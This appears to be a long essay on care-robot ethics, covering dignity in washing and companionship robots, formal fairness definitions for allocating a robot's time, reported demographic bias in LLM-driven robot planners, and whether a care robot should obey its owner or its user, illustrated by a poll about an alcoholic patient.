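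The approach has more trouble with patients in a persistent vegetative state, who are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. Nussbaum grounds people's claims in human birth and "minimal agency", and she describes human life largely through what people can do and strive for. These patients do not strive for anything. If dignity depends on agency, they have no dignity to violate, even if a robot handles them like parcels when it turns them in bed. German law rules this out because it protects the dignity of every human being.

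The objection succeeds for vegetative patients, but extending it to most people in need of care seems to go too far. Nussbaum keeps the full list for people with dementia and severe mental disabilities, and wants society to spend more on helping them reach the minimum. The simplest repair is to keep inviolable worth alongside the list, so that the limits on force and exposure protect everyone the robot touches. Designers can then use the list to decide what else the robot should do for those who can benefit.

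### Washing and toileting

Felber and colleagues argue that because most adults wash and use the toilet alone, help from another person can intrude on dignity-of-self in a way that help from a tool does not. They would let robots assist with toileting, showering and dressing, and leave hair care, medical examinations, cooking and meals to people. They expect carers to benefit too, because they would have more time for conversation and patients would have fewer chances to sexually harass them.

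*Does Humanness Matter?* (Mihailov and Wangmo, 2025) draws on interviews with 27 older people, 17 family caregivers and 23 professional caregivers in Switzerland about several technologies, including Pepper, a talking humanoid robot. One older woman said that she would rather have a robot bathe her than a series of different caregivers. A relative said that shame persists into advanced dementia, especially in men who have to be washed by women. But another older participant said that a robot could bring food and tablets but should not handle "the personal things".

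The interviews show that both preferences exist, but not how common either is. The researchers recruited participants through advertisements and personal contacts in one German-speaking part of the country, and do not claim that the sample is representative. Pepper cannot wash anybody, so participants had to guess what they would prefer.

Mihailov and Wangmo attribute a robot's appeal to its inability to judge. People judge one another by smell and appearance, and a robot need not. This explanation is persuasive as long as the robot is the only observer. If an employee of the care company can watch through the camera, the old man still has someone to feel ashamed in front of, and he may not know who it is.

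The opposite worry is that a robot will treat the person it cares for as an object. Human carers can do this too. Sharkey describes a 2012 BBC documentary for which a daughter hid a camera in her mother's room in a care home. Carers washed the mother without speaking to her, pulled her about "like a slab of meat" and slapped her. A robot would not slap anyone in anger, but it would wash someone without a word unless somebody designed it to speak. The fact that a robot never loses its temper is therefore a poor argument that it preserves dignity.

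Mihailov and Wangmo also repeat a story about a bedridden 92-year-old woman in a nursing home who told her nephew that the staff had taken her dignity because she had to wait for them to change her nappies. A robot that came at once, or another nurse, might have spared her the wait. In the same passage, a 75-year-old says that a feeding robot might be better than a nurse because the person eating would control when the spoon comes. Felber and colleagues would have humans, not robots, help people eat. Their division of tasks is a reasonable default, but each person should be able to change it, and change it back, in the robot's settings.

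### A seal for someone with dementia

Paro is a furry robot seal, about as heavy as a human baby, that moves and makes noises when someone strokes it. Sharkey retells the case of a woman with dementia who had not spoken for over a year. She pulled Paro towards her and began to talk about the animals on the farm where she grew up. Afterwards she communicated a little more with staff and family. The story comes from Paro's inventor, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how a companion robot might support affiliation and play.

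One concern is that giving an adult a cuddly toy treats her as a child. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* (Hung, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines this concern in Canadian care homes. Ten people with dementia took part in a study of Paro, and another 36 residents, aged about 87 on average, took part in a year-long study of Lovot, a small wheeled robot that approaches people and responds to hugs. Sessions lasted 5 to 30 minutes, with staff or researchers present. Most residents did not report feeling infantilised. Two women in the Lovot study said the robots were for other people, who were "more needy". In the Paro study, a son found his mother's group session childish and embarrassing, though she was enjoying it. He came to accept it after talking it over with his siblings.

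The team reports only three complaints, but it ran the sessions itself and presents the complaints as selected examples, not a systematic count. Three of the ten people in the Paro study had late-stage dementia and might have been unable to say so if they felt patronised. The researchers took a smile or an outstretched hand as consent and turning away as refusal, and they acknowledge that such cues are easy to misread.

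The son and his mother were arguing about different kinds of dignity. He was reasonably worried about comportment, because a care worker who sees a woman talking to a toy may start to treat her like a toddler. His mother gained company and play from the toy. It seems right to side with her, since the harm he feared depends on how other people react, and they can learn to react better.

The clearest failures Hung and colleagues report were in how people used the robots. Staff in one home invited only English speakers to the Paro sessions, while an 85-year-old Mandarin speaker sat nearby and watched. When a researcher offered her the robotic seal, she hugged and kissed it and told it about her white cat. The team left a Paro at a home after the project ended, and later found that staff had given it to residents without supervision. Nobody was harmed, but staff had used a robot that works with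 a facilitator present as a substitute for the facilitator.

People without dementia can be much harsher. For *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company*, Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues interviewed 16 people aged 65 to 89 who lived alone in an Australian city, and showed them videos, each about a minute long, of three robots: ElliQ, a talking home assistant; Vector, a toy-like vehicle with blinking eyes; and Biscuit, a furry dog. Several found Vector patronising. One woman called it "a kids' toy" and said she might need help, but not that. Many liked Biscuit and called it beautiful or affectionate, but the same woman was furious that anyone would think of older people in this way. Another participant, who had avoided small talk all her life, objected that she would have to pretend to be happy with it.

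So looking like an animal and looking like a toy are different properties, and a designer can keep one without the other. The interviews cannot establish much more than that, because no participant touched a robot, two of the three videos resembled advertisements, and everyone saw the dog last, after an assistant that many found bossy.

### A machine that marks its user as frail

A robot can do its job politely and still embarrass its owner in front of visiting neighbours. In *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, Hofstede, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues (2025) put robots in older people's homes for two weeks in the Netherlands and Switzerland and six weeks in Italy. The 90 participants were older people and their family and professional caregivers, although nine of the Swiss participants only discussed the system in focus groups. The robots gave spoken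 reminders about medicines, meals and activities. Most of the robots were Misty, a tabletop machine with large eyes and moving arms. The Dutch homes also tried Lizz, a character on a tablet.

Some of the older people were ashamed to have a robot at home because they saw it as a sign that they needed care. The researchers, who took notes instead of recordings, do not report how many felt this way. They suggest that such feelings emerge only after long use, but in their own results the feelings were already present at the installation visits. Designers may therefore be able to discover the problem before anyone has lived with the robot.

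A caregiver thought Lizz would be less embarrassing because it was less noticeable, but some older people preferred Misty because Lizz was easy to knock over. Most also said the system would be more useful to someone frailer than themselves. The two women in the Lovot study said much the same, as did several of the Australians. One of the Australians, half joking, imagined a visitor catching her talking to a robot and deciding that it was "time for her to move on". She was afraid of losing her home as well as her pride.

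People who think that the robot is for somebody else may be right, in which case the researchers recruited the wrong people. They may also be underestimating how much help they need, and Hofstede and colleagues admit that they cannot tell which. Stigma would also lead people to give the same answers.

A smaller or plainer device is the natural remedy, and a company could go further and make something that people of any age might buy. Laitinen and colleagues would add a caution, because they regard dependence as an ordinary part of human life and find it hard to defend the view that needing a machine is undignified. Hiding the device spares the user embarrassment but does not change that view. Still, an old woman should not have to display a robot she is ashamed of, since she is not responsible for changing society's attitude to frailty.

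### Sparrow's nursing home

The strongest case against robot care would apply even if nobody felt ashamed or patronised. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, imagines a nursing home without human staff. Beds lift the residents, a machine like a cross between an octopus and a car wash bathes them, and robot companions chat to them all day. They are happy. Apart from the residents, nobody has set foot in the building for five years. Sparrow considers this a dystopia, and his reasons amount to the following argument:

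1. How well a life goes depends on certain objective goods, and not only on being happy or getting what one wants.
2. Two of these goods are recognition, which is having relationships that acknowledge us as particular people and valued members of a community, and respect, which is having our aims count equally with other people's.
3. Robots cannot provide either good, because they have no inner life and do not share our vulnerability.
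4. Therefore people whom only robots care for lack both goods, even if they are happy and never notice.

In support of the first premise, Sparrow points out that strapping people to their beds and keeping them in ecstasy on morphine would be a bad way to care for them. Getting what one wants is no better a measure than pleasure, because people in bad conditions learn to want less. This leaves open the case of someone who understands the loss and prefers the robot anyway. Sparrow concedes that people might well prefer robots for bathing and dressing, or to avoid moving into an institution, but replies that they choose from the options available, which engineers, officials and companies determine.

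The third premise may be true, but it matters less than it seems to, because recognition does not have to come from whoever gives the bath. Sparrow notes that when people choose a robot, others can show them respect by honouring the choice. Laitinen and colleagues think care by robots alone amounts to neglect, but that this may not matter much if a person has plenty of human contact elsewhere. On this view, the robotic nursing home is as bad as Sparrow says, but a robot bath may be fine for a man whose daughter comes to lunch every day.

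Mihailov and Wangmo similarly argue that reducing human contact is not the same as emotional neglect, provided that a person still has the level of contact needed to live well. They complain that Sparrow never defines this level, but they do not define it either. They also call humanness a *dual character concept*, with a descriptive sense and an ideal one, as "father" can mean a biological parent or someone who behaves as a father should. In the descriptive sense, human beings are capable of cruelty as well as empathy, so more human contact is not always better. This is true but does not refute Sparrow, who admits that human carers often fail to give recognition but argues that we consider this a moral failing.

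Sparrow doubts that anyone will ever build the nursing home he describes, but he shares Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe's worry about economic pressure and expects providers to use robots in place of staff. Mihailov and Wangmo think large-scale replacement is unlikely because care is not a set of standard tasks like assembling a car, and because the need for human labour went up when Japanese homes introduced robots. The unsupervised use of Paro in Canada is a small piece of evidence for Sparrow's prediction. Even small-scale replacement can do harm. If the old man talks to nobody all day except the carer who washes him, he loses all his company when a robot takes over the washing.

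### What an inspector could check

Much of this can go at the bottom of a values hierarchy, as requirements that someone could test:

- The robot announces each movement, waits for agreement before it touches the person, and stops when the person tells it to or pulls away.
- It uses the name and form of address that the person chose.
- Nobody can see the person undressed, in the room or through a camera, without the person's consent.
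- Help with the toilet arrives within an agreed number of minutes.
- Anyone who wants a human carer instead can have one without a longer wait.
- The person spends no less time with other people than before the robot came.

An engineer can build the first two into the robot, but the last two are up to the care company. An inspector could check those from rotas and visitor records, though minutes of contact are a crude measure of recognition, since the carers in the BBC documentary also spent time with their resident.

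Other parts of dignity can't be measured this way. No measurement will show whether a machine looks like a toy, but a company can show people a one-minute video before it orders five hundred of them. It should expect disagreement, since the same robot dog delighted some of the Australians and disgusted others. It is even harder to find out whether a person feels humiliated. People with advanced dementia can't answer a questionnaire, and those who can may have lowered their expectations. A woman who has learned that she will otherwise wait forty minutes in a wet bed will probably say yes when the robot asks to lift her, even if she finds it humiliating.

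## What fairness asks of a robot's design

When a robot serves more than one person, its designers have to decide who gets its time and in what order. A woman may wait forty minutes in a wet bed because the robot is busy with somebody else. The principle "be fair" is not enough to make this decision, because it can mean several different instructions, and no robot can follow them all at once.

### Forty-five minutes for two patients

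Suppose that a therapy robot has 45 minutes before the ward closes. Patient A needs 60 minutes of exercises and patient B needs 30. Here are three rules that reasonable people might give it:

| Rule | Minutes for A | Minutes for B | Share of need met (A, B) | Sessions finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 22.5 | 22.5 | 37.5%, 75% | None |
| Equal shares of need | 30 | 15 | 50%, 50% | None |
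| Most finished sessions | 15 | 30 | 25%, 100% | B's |

Dividing the time equally meets three-quarters of B's need but little more than a third of A's. Meeting the same share of each person's need corrects this, but then nobody finishes, and if half a session does no good, the robot has wasted all 45 minutes. In that case it would be better to finish B's session. But a robot that follows this rule every day will regularly give the least time to people like A, who need the most, because a long session uses up time that could have finished a shorter one.

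In the values hierarchy, the rules are competing norms under the same value. The team has to pick one before it can write a design requirement, and better engineering won't settle which one to pick.

### Three definitions

Researchers have turned rules like these into formulas that a planner can apply.

*Demographic parity* compares groups. A robot satisfies it if its decisions are statistically independent of the group a person belongs to. For any decision u and any two groups a and b:

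P(u | a) = P(u | b)

Under perfect parity, a rescue robot is as likely to find an older person as a younger one. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a robot falls short of this as the largest gap between the two probabilities.

Parity compares groups, such as men and women, over many mornings, rather than individuals such as A and B. It also doesn't account for need. If older patients usually need longer sessions, a robot that gives every age group the same minutes satisfies parity but leaves older patients further short of the time they need than younger ones. Liu and colleagues define another measure that compares only people in the same circumstances. When circumstances differ between groups, a robot can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

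*Maximin* concerns only whoever does worst. If uᵢ(x) is how well person i does under allocation x, the robot chooses the x that makes the smallest of these numbers as large as possible:

maximise over x: minᵢ uᵢ(x)

*Fair navigation planning* (Brandão, 2020) calls this Rawlsian, after the political philosopher John Rawls. Somebody still has to decide what u measures, so the disagreement in the table becomes a disagreement about how to define u. If u is minutes, maximin gives each patient 22.5 minutes. If u is the share of need met, A gets 30 minutes and B gets 15. If u is the number of finished sessions, maximin can't rank the options, because A cannot finish in 45 minutes and so the smallest number is zero whatever the robot does.

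A *minimum-share constraint* guarantees everyone a floor. The version here comes from Claure, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*. If nᵢ(t) is the number of turns that person i has had by turn t, then at every point:

nᵢ(t) / t ≥ v − 1/t

Here v is the guaranteed share, and the 1/t term is there because turns cannot be split. With K people, v cannot be more than 1/K. A guaranteed third would give A and B at least 15 minutes each, which every row of the table meets. A guaranteed half allows only equal time. The constraint rules out neglect, but someone still has to choose v and decide how the robot should use the remaining time.

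### A rescue drone over Oxford

Brandão applied definitions of this kind to a simulated drone that looks for victims after a disaster in Oxford. The drone starts from a base near the city centre and can fly only a limited distance before it has to return to recharge. It is instructed to find as many people as possible, which seems neutral.

Because census data show that many people live around the base, the planner has the drone search that area thoroughly. But the centre of Oxford is full of undergraduates, so the people along the route are mostly young, while ages across the whole city are much more evenly spread. The bias came from where people live, not from any preference about age that someone gave the planner.

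Even if a rescue drone's purpose is to find the most people, Brandão points out that disaster teams also try to reach the people most at risk first, including older people and children. The route is unfair by that principle. Demographic parity is an odd way to express it, though, because a team that put the most vulnerable first would want older people to make up a larger share of those found than of the population. Brandão uses parity only as an example. His definition of "affirmative action", under which the team sets whatever ratio it wants, would fit the principle better. Parity is the special case in which the target ratio matches the make-up of the whole city.

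He next had a computer search for routes that find many people and whose finds closely match the ages of the city as a whole. The best routes form a *Pareto curve*, along which the drone cannot do better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Moving towards parity means finding fewer people, since older people in Oxford live further out and further apart. In a real disaster, moving towards parity would leave some people under the rubble whom the drone would otherwise have found, probably most of them young.

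None of the routes reached exact parity. A sample of a city matches the whole only by chance, and Brandão's search method, which evolves better routes from earlier ones, cannot guarantee the best result. Checking every possible route would take too long.

Standard route planners can guarantee the best route only if a route's score is the sum of the scores of its parts. This is true of distance but not of parity. For example, a street of students and a street of pensioners are each very unlike the city as a whole, so a planner that scored streets one at a time would avoid both, even though a route through the two might match the city's ages well. Brandão found that a planner using an additive approximation would produce twice as much unfairness. An engineer therefore has to choose between a planner that aims at parity but can't guarantee the best route and one that reliably optimises the wrong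 measure.

His result on gender is more worrying because it concerns a rule that many people would write down without hesitation. He compared demographic parity, which requires the city's own ratio of men to women, with a strict 50-50 rule. Both men and women did worse under the strict rule.

Suppose, for example, that a drone would find 60 men and 55 women on one route, and 40 of each on another. A 50-50 rule would select the second route, leaving behind 20 men and 15 women whom the drone could have found. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and it is hard to see how it is fair to anyone. Maximin would avoid it here by selecting the first route, where the drone would find 55 people from the worse-off group instead of 40.

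Correcting one bias can also reveal or create another. Brandão imagines a team that corrects for health and age and later discovers that its drone favours rich neighbourhoods. Corrections also need data. A planner that balances ages needs a map of where older people live, which burglars could use to find targets. Many disaster areas have no detailed census, but a team there can still aim for fairness between neighbourhoods, which needs only an ordinary map.

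### Turns at Tetris

The drone's planner starts with rough information about where people are, but a robot in a team may have to learn about people as it works. Claure, Chen and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that brings engine parts to a fast worker and a slow one. The robot can learn which is which only by giving parts to both and observing how fast each one works.

This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, which takes its name from a gambler in front of several slot machines with unknown payouts. If the gambler sticks with the machine that has paid best so far, he may miss a better one, but if he keeps experimenting he wastes money on bad ones. A common solution, the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, gives each machine (or worker) a score:

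average reward so far + 2√(ln T / n)

T is the total number of turns and n is the number that this worker has had. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as n grows. The robot always serves the worker with the higher score, so once it has seen enough of both workers, the slower one gets hardly any more parts.

Claure and colleagues prevent this by dividing time into blocks of 1/v turns, where v is each worker's minimum share of turns, and reserving one turn in each block for every worker. With two workers and a minimum of 25%, a block has four turns. One worker gets the first, the other gets the third, and whoever has the higher score gets the second and fourth. With a minimum of 33%, each block has only one unreserved turn out of three, and with 50% the workers alternate.

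They prove that the robot still learns efficiently. Its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with a robot that knows from the start who is better, grows roughly in line with √(TK ln T), much as it does without a floor. Both robots obey the same floor, so regret leaves out any reward lost because of the reserved turns.

To see how people would react, the team had pairs of strangers play Tetris together online. They recruited 290 people, paid each one dollar, and analysed data from 282. Each game had 30 turns of seven falling blocks. The algorithm decided who controlled the blocks on each turn, and both players shared the score. Each game had a floor of 25%, 33% or 50%, and the researchers labelled the lower scorer in each pair the weaker player.

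Weaker players trusted the system more with a floor of 33% than with one of 25% (p = .037). They also trusted it more at 50% than at 25%, but that difference was not significant (p = .061). These results are not evidence that a floor of 33% is better than one of 50%.

The researchers had expected higher floors to lower the team's score, since they give more turns to the worse player. The scores did not differ significantly, and the median was higher with higher floors. With a floor of 25%, the weaker players scored less on the turns they got, perhaps because they had stopped trying. The results are encouraging for anyone who wants a floor, but the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a loss in score. A floor could greatly reduce output in a factory where one worker is five times as fast as another.

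Players' ratings of fairness did not differ significantly between the three floors. Some weaker players thought the better player deserved more turns. One player who noticed the favouritism wrote that it "makes sense but was why it felt unfair". In the 25% games, however, weaker players rated their own treatment as less fair than stronger players rated theirs, at 3.97 against 4.82 on a seven-point scale. Trust and perceived fairness evidently differ, so a company that measures only one of them may miss a problem with the other.

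The study did not test a version of the game without a minimum share of turns, because in pilots that version distributed turns much as the 25% version did. It also did not use a physical robot, and missing a turn at Tetris matters less than missing half of one's physiotherapy.

A robot that treats teammates unequally can also affect how they get on with one another. *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (Claure, 2024) reports from a series of experiments that unfair allocation could cause tension in a team, and that people who received more from a machine felt empowered over their teammates.

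### Fairness from minute to minute

Claure also points out that algorithms for loans or job interviews make one-off decisions, while a robot keeps allocating for as long as it works. The Tetris players gave their judgment only once, at the end. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) studied how people perceive fairness during the interaction.

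Forty people each played two-minute rounds of the arcade game Space Invaders against a robot called Shutter and earned a one-dollar bonus for every win. A small humanoid robot, Nao, could help either side by shooting aliens. In one round it helped both sides equally. In another it helped only one side for the first minute and both equally afterwards, and in a third it helped both equally for the first minute and only one side afterwards. The favoured player was Shutter for half of the participants and the participant for the other half. Afterwards they watched a video of each round, which stopped near the beginning, middle and end, and rated at each stop how fair Nao's support had been so far.

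The ratings fell after one-sided help. When a minute of it came first, the average dropped from 2.88 out of 5 to 1.92. A minute of equal help then raised it only to 2.22, which was not a significant change. When the one-sided help came last, the average fell from 3.28 in the middle to 1.82 at the end. The researchers expected people to judge a whole round more harshly if the unfairness came last, but people gave both kinds of unequal round almost the same mark, 1.60 and 1.63, compared with 3.48 for the equal round. Their trust in Nao's morals also fell.

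People who had received the extra help also rated Nao's fairness low, at 2.45 overall, compared with 1.96 among those who lost out. The difference was not quite significant (p = .07).

For the therapy robot, this suggests that a schedule that evens out by Friday may still seem unfair on Tuesday. The minimum-share constraint has an advantage because it applies throughout the task, not just at the end. But Nao only went back to helping the players equally, and never gave the neglected player extra help to compensate. A robot that finished B's session today and put A first tomorrow might do better, particularly if it told A about the plan.

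### Unfairness that nobody specified

In Oxford, anyone with the census could work out why the drone favoured the young. The cause is harder to find when a robot has learned its behaviour. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) traces bias to the training data, the model, the way people use the robot, and the society around it. Leaving out a person's gender does not guarantee that the robot ignores it. For example, a robot that learns to navigate from recordings of people's movements may pick up differences between men and women that a human observer could not see in them.

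Language models bring in associations from text that often has nothing to do with robots. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B on the kinds of decisions a robot's planner might make. The prompt described a robot's job, such as rescue or security, and then a person. The researchers calculated which option the model gave the highest probability.

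GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind people as partners in a factory. It predicted a dirty office for a "gypsy" person but not for a Romani person, although both words refer to the same people. It selected sadness as the facial expression for greeting a blind person. Mistral 7B rated Palestinian and Muslim people as high security risks. In the rescue task, however, both models gave low priority to white and able-bodied people.

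Both models behind these results are now obsolete, and the prompts gave them only a label. No sensible designer would write such a prompt deliberately, but a robot could produce one by accident if it fills in a template with whatever it has inferred about a person.

The closest thing to a retest is a study of self-driving cars, *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 3,157 written descriptions of street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, added a detail about the pedestrian, changed nothing else, and asked four language models whether the car should stop. Human drivers are a poor standard for comparison, because an earlier American study cited in the paper found that Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white ones for a driver to give way.

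A small version of Qwen-3 stopped for 92% of pedestrians whose gender was not mentioned, 61% of women and only 10% of people described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped almost every time, but slightly less often (95%) for paralysed pedestrians. Most of GPT-4o's differences were not statistically significant, and some of those that were came to only half a percentage point. All four models stopped less often for paralysed pedestrians than for others. They may have inferred that a paralysed person could not be about to step off the kerb, even though the scene implied otherwise, but that inference could endanger someone crossing in a powered wheelchair.

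Even GPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026, and such biases may fade with each generation. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models for hiring bias, using pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The one model from 2023 called back applicants with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black names, of up to 3.01 points. The largest gap was in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the same size that treated nearly all pedestrians alike. Bias can therefore change direction between generations, and a model's record on one task is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

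A model's bias can also depend on the language it is used in. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, a 2026 audit of eleven models asked to prioritize emergency calls, found that gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin Chinese and racial bias more pronounced in English. A care robot that passes its tests in English may therefore need new tests before it is used in Mandarin.

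A care robot's bias may show in its tone. Korpan (2025), in *Encoding Inequity*, had GPT-4o play a caregiving robot for people with 138 different labels and describe its character and duties. Its descriptions were less positive for disabled people than for racial and national groups, and used shorter sentences. These descriptions don't show how a robot would behave, and short sentences may help some people with dementia and insult others. But a robot that speaks to every disabled person as though they had trouble following would treat them unfairly and fail to respect their dignity.

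The clearest example of unfair allocation comes from the January 2026 study by Liu and colleagues. In their simulated office, a robot had to deliver a confidential document about maternity, holiday or sick leave to one of two human-resources staff, whose offices were equally far away. The prompt described one as Tom, 25 and Asian, and the other as Mary, 55 and American. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 consistently sent the document to Mary, whatever kind of leave it concerned.

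An engineer who watched a single delivery would see nothing that looked like discrimination, but after a month Mary would notice that she had done all the work. The study has only two profiles, which differ in gender, age and origin, so it cannot show which of these mattered. Liu and colleagues guess that Mary seemed more experienced.

In a second test, the robot chose which of two people should receive a parcel first, and the prompt gave each person's rate of complaints. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini favoured one person and o1 favoured the other. A company that switched models could therefore reverse the order of its customers' deliveries without changing its instructions.

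They reduce this unfairness by adding noise. Before the profiles reach the model, a filter sometimes swaps Tom's name, age or origin for Mary's, and the reverse. The more often it swaps them, the more evenly the robot divides the work. They also prove a limit on the unfairness that remains. If the profiles contain a single detail with two possible values and the filter swaps it 30% of the time, one person's expected burden can be at most 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times, the other's. If the filter swaps it half the time, the expected burdens must be equal.

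This works without retraining the model, but it seems a roundabout way to share out letters. The office could instead have the robot alternate between Tom and Mary, so the planner would not need to know anything about them. Noise also does harm when a personal detail matters, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge for clinical decisions. If a filter scrambled A's and B's medical needs, the therapy robot could no longer give them equal shares of what they need.

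Designers can also remove details about the pedestrian. Yoldas and colleagues found that, on average, their models stopped more often when they had no information about who the pedestrian was. Removing these details takes care, because the model that turned their street photographs into text included the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being prompted to. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) recommends that developers keep auditing a robot's models and behaviour after it goes into service. It also warns that people tend to think such models are more objective than humans, so complaints may be slow to arrive.

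### Who should pick the definition

Somebody has to choose the standard for an audit. Brandão wants all stakeholders to take part, and his simulations are meant to give them something specific to argue about. A rescue coordinator who sees the Oxford curve can pick a point on it, knowing how many fewer people the drone will find. People who would have voted for a 50-50 rule may change their minds when they see that it helps neither men nor women. The engineers' proper job is to show what each definition of fairness would do. If nobody else chooses one, the engineers will have to, because the software must use the 45 minutes somehow.

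Stakeholders tend to favour rules that serve their own interests. Patient A will favour meeting the same share of each patient's need. Patient B will favour completing sessions, and so will the clinic if insurers pay it for each completed session. Rawls suggested that people choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own place in society. A clinic can come fairly close to this by settling the rule with patients' representatives before the robot arrives, when nobody knows who will need the long sessions. It should publish the rule and let a therapist override it. A city could likewise agree on its rescue priorities before an earthquake, and make sure that someone represents the older people on its outskirts.

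Asking people afterwards whether the robot treated them fairly is useful but not enough, because they may not have seen what it did. The Tetris players could see every turn, but an old man at the edge of Oxford would never learn that the drone had used up its battery over the student houses, and Mary might think it was just a busy month. Somebody has to compare the robot's logs with the agreed rule. It should not be only the company that owns the robot, since the company controls the settings and is rarely the one waiting for the robot's help.

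## Whether a care robot should serve its owner or its user's wellbeing

The company that owns a care robot may want it to do one thing while the person it looks after wants another. In 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank on robot design and policy, invented a case of this kind for a poll. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) gives the results. In the case, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic, is too frail to cook or fetch things, so a care robot in her house does both. Her doctor advises her to stop drinking because it will make her condition worse, but she tells the robot to bring her a drink. The case raises the question of whether it matters who paid for the robot.

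### Who is who in Emma's house

A care robot has a buyer, a person entitled to give it orders, and an end user, whom it looks after. Emma could fill all three roles, or the hospital might have bought the robot and her daughter might hold the password, so that Emma can give only the orders her daughter allows. Other people are bystanders, such as a neighbour who visits or a grandson who finds the half-full glass.

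The things a care robot handles, such as a bottle of gin, may belong to someone other than the robot's owner. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018) describes a robot that learned which objects belonged to whom. When a second user told it to throw away something that belonged to the first user, it refused and apologised. The second user then claimed to own the object, and the robot threw it away. A home robot that accepts whatever people tell it about ownership will be easy to fool.

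In *Designing for Caregiving* (2022), a study of senior living communities, all but one of the caregivers wanted some people's orders to the robot to count for more than others'. One suggested that a nurse manager should program its priorities. Another remembered a resident who had said "I want somebody to kill me", and pointed out that a robot should not do everything people ask.

What Emma orders, what she wants and what is good for her can also differ. She may order gin because she wants to sleep, when dinner would do her more good. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that works out their underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. The advantage shrinks if the robot's model of the person is wrong, for example because it leaves out something she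 cares about, and they suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience. But "better" here means better by the person's own preferences. If Emma, on reflection, would rather drink than live longer, a robot that understands her perfectly will bring the gin, so the proof doesn't settle whether a robot should put her health ahead of her preferences.

### What 325 readers answered

The poll also included Jack, who is 42 and severely obese, has lost the use of his right side after a stroke, and wants junk food against his doctor's advice. Readers said how often the robot should obey if the patient owned it, and how often if somebody else did. Of 325 respondents, more than three-quarters thought the robot should at least sometimes obey a patient who owned it, but fewer than half thought so when somebody else owned it. Most of the change in answers was from "always" to "never". Almost half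 of those who wanted the robot always to obey a patient who owned it said it should never obey one who didn't.

When the poll asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owns it, readers split evenly. This result is reasonably consistent with the earlier answers, although Robohub presents the two as a contrast. The share of people who would let the robot obey fell by more than 25 percentage points, which could happen if only a little over a quarter of readers cared about ownership.

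Open Roboethics initiative's *Should ownership influence decision making of a care robot?* invited anyone reading the website to vote, so its percentages are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. People who read about robot ethics in their spare time are unusual, and probably few of them depend on a carer. The shift between the two versions is better evidence, since the same people answered both and only the ownership changed. Even so, a reader who sees both versions together may infer that ownership is supposed to matter. It would have been better to show each version to different people.

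The poll also didn't distinguish between possible owners. A reader who pictured a hospital may have assumed a doctor was in charge, and might have answered differently if the owner were an insurer.

### The argument from property

One reader wrote that "People should be able to do whatever they want with their property." Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Owners may decide what to do with their property, provided that they harm nobody else.
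2. The robot is the property of whoever bought it.
3. Therefore the robot should do what its buyer wants.

If Emma bought the robot, she gets her drink, and if the hospital bought it, the hospital decides.

Owning a thing doesn't give the owner authority over the person who depends on it. A landlord can't decide what a tenant drinks in the flat. A hospital that lends a patient a wheelchair may forbid him to take it on a motorway, but it may not make the wheels lock whenever he turns towards the pub. An insurer is an even worse candidate for that authority, because it saves money if Emma stops drinking and might save more if it could show that she had ignored medical advice.

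The argument is stronger when Emma owns the robot, but even then it shows only that other people should not interfere with how she uses it. A manufacturer doesn't have to sell a robot that pours gin, as long as it tells her before she buys that the robot won't.

People may also object to a robot's owner mainly because of the data that owner could see. Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns The Robot?*, held workshops with 22 people about robots that coach users in wellbeing. In a group of four humanities researchers, participants ruled out using a robot whose data their employer could see, and worried that they would have to "perform a type of wellness" for it. They suggested they would trust a healthcare provider more. Axelsson and colleagues note that participants used "robot ownership" as shorthand for ownership of the data. Four people is a very small sample, but their worry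 is sensible, and changing who can see the data would address it even if the robot's owner stayed the same.

### The argument from autonomy

Tom Sorell and Heather Draper drew up an ethical framework for ACCOMPANY, a European project to develop a robot companion for older people at home, and they argue that autonomy should weigh heavily. Draper, Sorell and colleagues, in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, conclude that the respect we show for younger adults' wishes should not lapse in old age unless the older person has freely relaxed it. Applied to Emma, the argument is roughly this:

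1. A competent adult may take risks with her own health.
2. She does not lose that right by growing old or by needing help to act on her choices.
3. The robot does for Emma what her legs used to do.
4. Therefore it should bring her the drink, whoever owns it.

The team discussed invented cases with 55 older people in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Participants often gave autonomy great weight, but some added that the person must be "of sound mind".

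The condition that the user be competent is difficult to apply to an alcoholic. Emma may be competent at noon but not after her fourth glass, and a robot is bad at telling the difference. Treating her as incompetent because of her diagnosis would take away her right to choose, but always treating her as competent would mean pouring drinks until she passes out. A robot should probably presume that she is competent, stop pouring at a limit she has agreed to in advance, and call a person when her competence is in doubt.

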